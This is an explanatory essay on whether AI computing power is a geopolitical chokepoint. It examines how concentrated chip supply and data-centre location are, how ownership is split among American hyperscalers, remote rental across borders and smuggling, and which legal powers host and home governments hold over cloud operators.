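# Is computing power a chokepoint for AI? Where the data centres are, who owns them, and what renting across borders changes

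## What would make computing power a chokepoint

Computing power for AI, or compute, means both the machines that carry out an AI model's calculations and the calculations themselves. The machines are AI chips, processors built for the vast amount of simple arithmetic that these models need. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend. A large model needs many chips, so operators connect thousands of them in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

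Most AI chips are in a few countries and belong to a few companies. Some people conclude that whoever controls the supply can deny AI to others. That would make computing power a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain whose controller can cut others off because they cannot find a replacement in time. Others reply that anyone can rent computing power from anywhere, so buyers blocked in one country will turn to another. The two sides disagree about substitutability, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost a buyer who loses one source of computing power can replace it with another.

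Computing power may be more of a chokepoint for training AI models than for running them. Training produces a model through a long computation in which thousands of chips adjust its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model does with an input. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy may need only a few dozen chips, but models have so many users that inference takes up most AI compute. A company that loses its supplier can look for small amounts of inference capacity from several sellers. For training, it normally wants one large block of connected chips, which fewer sellers have.

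### Renting a chip in another country

An organisation can buy its chips or rent them. According to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital trends, buyers are typically leading developers, who want the newest hardware to themselves and can afford the buildings to house it. Most others rent chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service.

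Suppose a software company in Brazil wants to train a model on chips in Virginia. It signs a contract with a cloud operator, a firm that rents out computers, for a set number of chips and weeks. The operator gives the company's engineers login credentials, and they upload their program and training data. Training may take weeks, and the engineers follow its progress from São Paulo. When it ends, they download the trained model as a file of weights, and the operator rents the chips to the next customer. Only data has crossed the border, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

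The operator can see only part of what a customer does with its hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators hold at least billing details and basic technical data on how the hardware was used. It suggests that they could probably build on such data to tell a large training run from inference and to measure how much compute it consumed. The operator can't tell what a model was trained on, or what its owner wants it for, without looking into the customer's code and data. Billing details identify the person or company paying, which may not be the one using the chips.

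An operator can cut off a customer more easily than it can understand what the customer is doing. It can close the account, and Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip could, as a crude measure, unplug it from the network or the power supply. An owner who rents out a machine therefore keeps a kind of control over it that a seller gives up.

### The layers of supply

Several companies help produce a chip before anyone can rent it, and market concentration varies a good deal between the stages of production. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, which date from about 2021 to 2023. Nvidia does not make the chips itself. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC in turn depends on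 machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds.

Data centres are further down the chain. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cloud operators come next. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 63 percent of global business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by Computer Weekly. That figure covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Users, including the developers of AI models, are at the end of the chain. Some companies occupy several of these positions. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models.

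A chokepoint can exist at one layer of the supply chain but not the next. If ASML refuses to sell to a chipmaker, the chipmaker cannot buy equivalent machines elsewhere. If Amazon refuses a cloud customer, the customer can try Microsoft, Google or one of the smaller firms that share the other 37 percent of the market. But the three largest providers are all American, so an order from Washington could bind them together. The US government may therefore be able to use cloud computing as a chokepoint even if no single provider can.

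The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off hurts. A country that can no longer buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, though they fall behind, while a tenant whose account closes loses the machines that same day. Tenants also can't stockpile rented hours the way a country can stockpile chips against an embargo, because unused computing time can't be saved for later.

### Four conditions

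The idea that a state can turn a commercial hub into a weapon owes much to *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that economic networks tend to grow lopsided, contrary to an older view that globalisation spreads power and makes everyone depend on everyone else. Newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and large providers operate more cheaply, until a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it for other purposes.

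A state with power over a network's hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Having the first power does not guarantee the second. Their clearest case of both is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. SWIFT linked roughly 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and the United States and its European allies, when they agreed, could both read its traffic and shut others out. The United States could also watch the internet on an enormous scale, because so many of the cables and companies were within its reach, but it did not close the network to other states. It lacked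 the legal machinery to make its internet companies do that, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests better. The oil market, by contrast, has so many sellers that no single point of control exists.

Four conditions for a chokepoint can be inferred from Farrell and Newman's account. There must be few suppliers. Those who are cut off must be unable to find or build a replacement in time. The controller must be able to see who is using the supply and exclude them, which takes legal authority as well as technical means. Exclusion must also cause serious loss, because people concede little to avoid a minor one.

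Sastry and colleagues made the corresponding argument for compute in 2024. They mainly wanted to know which of AI's ingredients governments could control in order to regulate it. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has a copy can make another. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them. A government can detect a large data centre by its size and electricity use, and can count the chips and measure their performance. For these reasons, and because the supply chain runs through a handful of companies, compute looks like the best ingredient to regulate.

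That covers the first condition well, at least for the upper layers, and much of the third. The paper concedes that a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing, and that the owner would have to monitor and report this. The evidence that replacement is difficult is strongest for chip-making equipment, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Even rich buyers were waiting months or years for large orders of chips when the paper appeared. Whether a replacement arrives "in time" depends on what the excluded party is trying to do. A start-up with a product to launch may not survive a six-month delay, while a government planning for the next decade can build an industry. Farrell and Newman expected that using a chokepoint would push its targets to develop alternatives, and they noted that the American decision to cut the Chinese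 telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers had already led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

Losing access to computing power appears to be very serious for developers of the most capable models. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months over the thirteen years to 2023, growing some 350 million-fold, and companies would hardly have paid for this if smaller training runs had worked as well. The loss may be modest for other purposes. Some specialised systems do well with little compute, and the World Bank cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that better techniques can substantially cut the cost of training an advanced model. Losing half of their chips would therefore not necessarily halve what developers can do.

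### The case that computation travels like email

The opposing argument is that computation is like email. People who send a message do not care where the mail server is, and a government that shuts down one server only drives its users to another. On this view, an AI job is also just a set of files, so a program that runs on H100s in Virginia will run on H100s in Norway. The extra distance adds a fraction of a second, which hardly matters in a computation that lasts for weeks. Sellers want customers, and every ban raises the price that sellers outside its reach can charge. Anyone who wants to deny compute to a determined buyer must therefore stop every seller in every country, because the buyer needs only one.

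There is good evidence that customers in dozens of countries run their work on machines abroad. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and ranks it as the most traded of the four foundations of AI that its report examines, ahead of internet connections, data and skills. American exports of cloud computing and data storage grew by 23 percent a year from 2006 and reached 8.3 billion dollars in 2023.

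Some figures in the same chapter fit its argument less well. In 2016–21 the United States supplied 87 percent of the world's cloud exports. China's share rose from 1 to 6 percent and Germany's fell from 10 to 6, which left about 1 percent for everybody else. When a service is easily traded but comes almost entirely from one country, that ease of trade is what makes foreign customers dependent on that country. The 8.3 billion dollars also equalled only 4 percent of the revenue of the three big cloud providers, perhaps partly because trade statistics leave out what an American company's foreign subsidiary sells from a data centre in the customer's own country. All of these figures cover cloud services in general, mostly from before the rush for AI chips, so they show that computing can be traded but are little help in judging how much AI capacity a displaced customer could find today.

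The email comparison is right about the files. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each parameter in two bytes. The weights then fill 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second moves them in

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds.

Real transfers lose some speed, but even a one-gigabit office line would need only about four and a half hours to send the model. The sender keeps the original, so two countries then have the model instead of one, and no authority can recall the copy.

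The chips that run the model have not moved in those 160 seconds, and they cannot be used twice at once. Sastry and colleagues call computing power rivalrous, an economists' term meaning that capacity occupied by one job is unavailable to any other until that job is finished. The comparison with email fails here because handling one more message takes almost none of a mail server's capacity, so there is always a server with room. One more training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, and if they are all busy, the newcomer has to outbid someone or wait.

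People who say that blocked compute will "move" often overlook this difference. One example is *Resolved*, a 2026 essay for student debaters on a proposed federal halt to the construction of large American data centres. It argues that a halt would move most of the projects to places such as the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia. That may well be true of future buildings, though the essay acknowledges that relocation would take a great deal of time and money, and that data-protection law and network delay would keep some work in the United States. Relocating projects is also much slower than sending a file, and Carnegie finds that most other countries complete them more slowly than the United States does.

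Even a tenant who only wants to switch operators faces some obstacles. The World Bank mentions fees for moving large amounts of data out of a cloud, and dependence on one provider's proprietary services. Applications that must respond at once, such as live speech recognition or robot control, work less well when the data centre is far away. For a large training run, these problems are probably minor compared with finding enough chips. A developer who has lost access to 20,000 rented chips needs an owner who has as many connected in one place, has not already rented them out, and is legally free to take the customer.

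## How much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Its exact share is hard to determine because nobody keeps a public register of AI chips and cloud companies treat the number at each site as confidential. Researchers rely instead on customs records, satellite images and the cloud companies' websites, each of which is incomplete.

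Estimates of AI computing power usually use H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak number of operations per second divided by that of an H100, so a chip that can do twice as many counts as two. The unit doesn't account for memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so the total is probably well above 20 million by now.

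### Following chips through customs

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the broadest estimate of where the chips went. Epoch's explorer of AI chip imports, released in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. By this estimate, 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so went to other countries.

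The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the explorer's figures, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The overall average is close to the recent figures because most of the chips are recent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the first half of 2026 added nearly as much capacity as all of 2025, and those eighteen months account for about three-quarters of the capacity supplied since 2022.

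Banyan Hill also puts China at 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but under 10 percent by performance, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Customs officers record goods in broad categories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, the heading for computers includes laptops and tablets as well as the servers that hold Nvidia's best chips, and Taiwan's trade agency publishes totals only for the whole heading. So analysts have to infer how much of the trade is AI hardware from the size and timing of shipments.

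A record that chips arrived in a country also doesn't prove that they stayed there. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had traced equipment reportedly found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte had shipped the system to Malaysia in late 2025. It held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules keep from China. Epoch AI found a similar discrepancy on a larger scale. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports of servers to China.

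These errors probably don't change the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of the 20 million sold by then, and the top of the range is about 8 percent. If the import figures missed all the smuggled chips, China's share could approach a fifth, and the United States would still have most of the world's AI compute.

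### Finding the machines

The May 2025 estimate, which put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced clusters in the United States and 14 to 15 percent in China, comes from a different method. Researchers list the large clusters they can find, estimate each one's performance and add up the results by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also ranks the United States first and China second, with marginal shares for the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan.

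A list of known clusters is incomplete, especially for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data in a note on AI trade, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and Chinese infrastructure is opaque. China's share is still higher in the cluster data than in the import figures. The different dates explain at least some of the gap, since American buyers took an unusually large part of the chips sold after May 2025.

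Epoch also surveys individual sites by comparing satellite images with building permits, local news, power agreements and company documents, as Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) describes. Cooling equipment makes the sites identifiable, because a building full of AI chips needs enormous chillers that are hard to hide. In late 2025 the survey covered 13 large American data centres with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

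The survey is better evidence about any single site than a customs record, because an analyst can see the building. But it is a poor guide to national shares, because it began with large American sites and still omits more than half of the world's compute.

Epoch AI names Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre, and estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to reach one gigawatt during 2026, enough electricity for about a million American homes. All five are in the United States: Colossus 2, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, Microsoft's at Fayetteville, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's at Abilene in Texas. The Indiana campus already had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 25 times the 20,000 chips our displaced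 developer needs.

### Where a cloud customer could train a model

Much of this capacity is not for rent to the public. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined where an ordinary cloud customer could get AI chips in October 2023. They checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and listed 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose a region when they place a job. The researchers recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered, chiefly the V100 (released in 2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100, then the newest.

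China had more regions with such chips than the United States, 27 to 22. But 18 American regions offered A100s, compared with nine in China, and eight offered H100s, while no Chinese region did. The only other region with H100s was in the Netherlands.

The paper uses these counts to divide the world into three groups. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries and territories had A100s or H100s and so could host model training. The paper calls this group the "Compute North", and India is its only member from the Global South. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which could run finished models but were often too slow to train them. Most of these were in Latin America, Southeast Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, but they also included Switzerland and Taiwan, the home of TSMC. All remaining countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips in these companies' public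 clouds.

The census counts regions, not chips, so a region with fifty H100s counts the same as one with fifty thousand. It omits Google's TPUs, private clusters and government-owned machines. Finland is classed as a desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD AI chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who generally thought that American regions had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting chips would probably have shown a larger American lead.

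Export controls explain why China had no H100s in its public clouds, but not why most other countries had older chips too. Some interviewees thought that new chips reach the United States first and spread later. Others pointed to economies of scale. Few customers train large models, and those abroad can use chips in the United States remotely, so cloud companies gain little by spreading their best chips across countries. They distribute older chips more evenly, to serve voice assistants and other uses that work less well when the chips are far away. If the second explanation is right, remote access has helped concentrate the best chips in the United States.

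### Buildings and announcements

Data-centre buildings are easier to count than chips. The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, compared with 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as cited in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites a report by the insurer Allianz Trade that puts the American share of the world's data centres at 45 percent. That is far below the American share of computing power.

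The number of data centres is a poor measure of AI computing power because they range from a few rooms of office servers to campuses with half a million AI chips. If 5,427 data centres are 45 percent of the world's total, the world has about 12,000. Epoch's 86 sites are less than 1 percent of that total but hold 44 percent of the AI compute.

A ranking that has circulated since 2025 is less accurate. It gives the United Arab Emirates 23 million H100-equivalents, second only to the United States, and the top ten countries a combined 79 million. *SAD dominiraju računalnom snagom za AI*, on the Croatian site Mreža, first credited the ranking to a company called TRG Datacenters, and the chart site Voronoi carried the same figures in English. A later Mreža article, *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, credited the 79 million total to Epoch's data, which made the total look more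 reliable than it was.

The world had bought only about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the UAE cannot have been running 23 million. The ranking also gives the number of chips in each country, and dividing the UAE's H100-equivalents by its chip count also shows that there is an error.

| Country | Chips | Claimed H100-equivalents | Claimed H100-equivalents per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
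| United States | 5.7 million | 39.6 million | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 188,000 | 23 million | 122 |
| Saudi Arabia | 54,000 | 7 million | 130 |
| South Korea | 20,000 | 5.1 million | 255 |
| China | 628,000 | 0.4 million | 0.6 |

Based on figures from Epoch AI, the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. Even if all 188,000 chips in the UAE had been that fast, they would have totalled less than half a million H100-equivalents.

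The likely cause is that somebody added announced data centres to existing ones. Epoch's cluster data include projects planned for as late as 2030, so the Federal Reserve shows them in a separate chart. A planned campus has an advertised capacity long before it has any chips. China publishes little about its plans, which would also explain why its figure is so low.

### The rest of the map

The import figures put 18 percent of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China. Of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, that share would be between two and three million, spread over many countries and owners. Our developer with 20,000 chips to replace would need less than one percent of it, while OpenAI would need more than half to replace the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates it was using at the time.

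Europe has training capacity but no boom comparable to America's. In the 2023 census, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom all had regions with A100s. Investment statistics suggest that the gap has since widened. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) reports that spending on computers is still below its 2022 peak in Britain and Canada and is not accelerating rapidly in the EU or Japan.

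Southeast Asia has changed faster. In October 2023, Malaysia had only one cloud region with AI chips, and all its chips were V100s. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines were ordinary computers and some probably went on to China, but the census is clearly out of date for this region.

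The census may be out of date for the Gulf too. In 2023 Saudi Arabia had one cloud region with V100s, while Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE had cloud regions with none of the AI chips the census counted. The Federal Reserve reports plans for notable expansion in the Middle East and Asia but expects the United States to keep its lead.

The six companies' clouds had no AI chips in several American allies. Belgium, Norway, Poland, Spain and the Philippines had cloud regions without AI chips, and Denmark, Portugal and Greece had no cloud regions. Some of these countries may have private or public clusters that the census could not detect, or may have built some since. But a rich ally without chips differs from a poor country without them because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, it may be able to build its own or use its influence with countries that have some.

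### What a host government can do

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind, and that small states have it as well as large ones. A government can send inspectors to a data centre, tax the building and its electricity, order the operator to disconnect a customer and, if its law allows, seize the machines. It could also require developers to submit their algorithms and data for an audit before training begins. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

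A government needs laws and information to use these powers, and Malaysia has been short of both. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the government has told operators with advanced chips to follow American export rules but has no specific law against sending the chips on to another country. The government can't do much to control the chips without knowing who bought them, and after the discovery in Shanghai the minister also urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers.

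A government that seized a cluster might also gain less than the price of the hardware suggests. A tenant with a few minutes' warning can copy its model to another country and delete what is left. The government would need people who can run the cluster, and in a few years it would need new chips, which it would probably have to buy from the same foreign suppliers.

Governments don't always stop foreign customers from using chips on their soil, even when they could. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 was remote, meaning that Chinese companies were using chips in other countries. It adds that the new American rule on such rentals did not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could still rent chips in Virginia.

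The host country may also have to share its authority over data centres, because cloud companies must obey the law at home as well as the law where their data centres stand. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law-enforcement agencies can demand data that an American company holds in any country. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act responds to this kind of dependence with four tiers of requirements for cloud services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the tiers set standards for European ownership as well as location, depending on how sensitive the infrastructure is.

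## Who owns the machines: American operators at home and abroad

The owner of a chip can matter as much as its location, because cloud companies must also obey the law in their home country. Five American hyperscalers (the industry's term for its largest data-centre and cloud companies) own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

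Google alone had about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs, while the other four relied mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. Adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggling would raise it to about 8 percent.

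Smaller American owners add to the national total. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), had about 850,000. Together they add about 7 percentage points, bringing the American share of the world's AI compute to at least 78 percent. Counting the smaller American neoclouds would raise it further.

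### From sales figures to owners

Few companies say how many AI chips they own, so Epoch starts from what the chip designers sell. Nvidia told investors that its largest cloud customers accounted for roughly half of its data-centre revenue in 2024 and 2025, but it did not say how much each one bought. Epoch therefore uses estimates from financial analysts, who put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88 percent of that revenue. Epoch assumes Microsoft bought nothing else, which puts Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue at 19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21 percent.

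Epoch then checks the result against what the buyers spent. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had held in 2025, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its capital budget on Nvidia's products during an AI building boom. That seems unlikely, so Epoch raised the estimate to about 13 percent.

Big buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10 percent discount, the average price is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 of the full price. Hyperscalers then get 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. Ownership of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips doesn't have to be estimated this way, because until the end of 2025 both companies apparently kept all the chips they designed and rented out access to them.

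Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few analysts' figures, some of them two years old. Epoch AI earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. Both versions show a large and growing share, but a difference of a few points means little.

The 71 percent is also easy to confuse with the 72 percent of compute that is located in the United States, according to Epoch's import data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, wherever they are, and American hyperscalers often build abroad. A Microsoft chip in Sweden therefore counts toward the American share of ownership but not of location, while a chip that a Canadian company installs in Texas counts only toward the American share of location.

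Ownership can be hard to determine even at a single site. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the property, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch counts the chips as Oracle's.

### Landlords and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI compute. Their cloud partners own virtually all the capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September.

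| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main owners of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
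| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into chips using the power that each type of server draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it relies on a power figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, a late surge in capacity or a mistake by OpenAI could explain the difference.

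The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of the 12 to 16 million then running. The rest served smaller developers, other kinds of AI, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social networks.

Owners often rent to their competitors. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which supplies Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic has also started to buy chips, ordering $21 billion of TPUs. Owning chips would protect it from a landlord who wants them back, but the American government can still give it orders directly. When the tenant is foreign, the landlord may be the only American company involved, and in that case Washington's influence depends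 on who owns the machines.

### American operators in other countries

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used public sources to try to find out how much of the computing power outside the United States is run by American companies. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about each of 193 countries, read the news articles and government announcements it found, and recorded who ran each data centre project. Their list, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth 360 billion dollars in total.

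American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment. The average American-run project therefore involved about four times as much investment as the average of the others. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by investment.

Money is only a rough measure of compute. A billion dollars buys more chips where land and labour are cheap, and large buyers get discounts. The list also includes projects that may never open. When Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity for "sovereign" projects, their question mentioned partnerships with large companies, which may have tilted the sample towards American firms.

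A bigger problem is that 36 percent of the investment has no identified operator. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of those projects has an American operator, to 84 percent, if all of them do. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75 percent. Companies from the host country are known to have run only 11 percent of the total, and Chinese companies 5 percent, or about 1 percent outside China. The Chinese figure is probably too low because data on China are poor.

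Richardson and colleagues use the 48 percent to estimate how much of the world's compute American law might reach. They take a Synergy Research Group figure that puts 54 percent of capacity in the United States and add the American-run part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76.

Synergy's 54 percent describes hyperscale data centres in general, and the sum treats China as if American companies ran half of its data centres. Epoch's import data are a better match for AI, with 72 percent of compute in the United States and 18 percent outside both countries. If American companies run 48 percent of that 18 percent, the total is

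0.72 + (0.18 × 0.48) = 0.81.

American operators abroad thus add only about nine percentage points to the share of AI computing power that the United States can already reach on its own soil. They matter more to the host countries, where they may run most of the AI computing power.

### Three governments and one data centre

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish three levels of national control: where the data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. They applied this to nine large cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries had cloud regions with AI chips. The European Union had 27 such regions, one more than the United States, but only a handful of European countries had any owned by a domestic company.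 The count leaves out small local providers, so it may understate what Europeans own.

A German company might train a model in a Microsoft data centre near Paris that is full of Nvidia chips. France controls the territory, while Microsoft and Nvidia are American. The German government can also give orders to the customer, but it cannot directly control the machines.

| Source of control | Government | What it can do at the Paris site | What limits it |
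| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | France, within EU law | Inspect the site, have a customer disconnected, seize the machines | It needs staff and software to keep them running |
| Operator | United States | Demand stored data, stop Microsoft from serving customers under sanctions | It must act through Microsoft, which also has to obey French law |
| Chip supplier | United States | Block deliveries of new Nvidia chips | The chips already in Paris keep working |

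Under the CLOUD Act, Washington could demand data stored in Paris. In June 2025 Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France from the American authorities, according to Ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*. That included data in a service it sold to French customers as sovereign. China's National Intelligence Law likewise obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work abroad, according to Tech Policy Press.

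But the CLOUD Act is a law about disclosure. With the right court order, American investigators could make Microsoft hand over the German company's files, presumably including the weights of its half-trained model, but they could not use the Act to stop the training. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the Act provides a panopticon, which lets a state gather information, but not a chokepoint, which lets it cut off access.

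### Ordering an operator to cut someone off

American law allows some cut-offs. Sanctions forbid American companies to serve people and organisations on a government list, whether the chips are in Virginia or Paris. Export controls were narrower, restricting shipments of chips but, in early 2026, still allowing Chinese companies to rent American chips in third countries. The American rule of November 2026 addresses that gap.

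The American government can also act quickly when it has the authority. According to Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox*, an American export-control order in 2026 forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide over a single weekend. Axon is a consultancy and was not a party to the case, and the order concerned models rather than rented chips. But if the account is accurate, a foreign customer of an American company may get very little warning.

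The German company in Paris isn't on a sanctions list or breaking any export rule. To cut it off, Washington would have to put it on a list or write a new rule. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators abroad could identify their customers and report large training runs, but Washington would probably need new rules to make them do so. The researchers expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims of authority with the host countries, as it did over data after the CLOUD Act. A government can send an order to an operator owned by one of its companies, but it still needs a legal basis for the order and a way to enforce it.

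If Washington had both, Microsoft would probably comply, because its headquarters and much of its business are in the United States and it could lose far more there than in France. The same order could also cover Amazon and Google, so to avoid it the German company would need a European operator with enough chips.

### How a host could respond

France could order Microsoft to keep serving the customer, and seize the data centre if it refused. But the government would then have to replace Microsoft's engineers and software, and a training run that stops for weeks in the meantime may be of little use to the customer. The threat of seizure could still make Washington hesitate, because every foreign government would then have reason to doubt American cloud companies.

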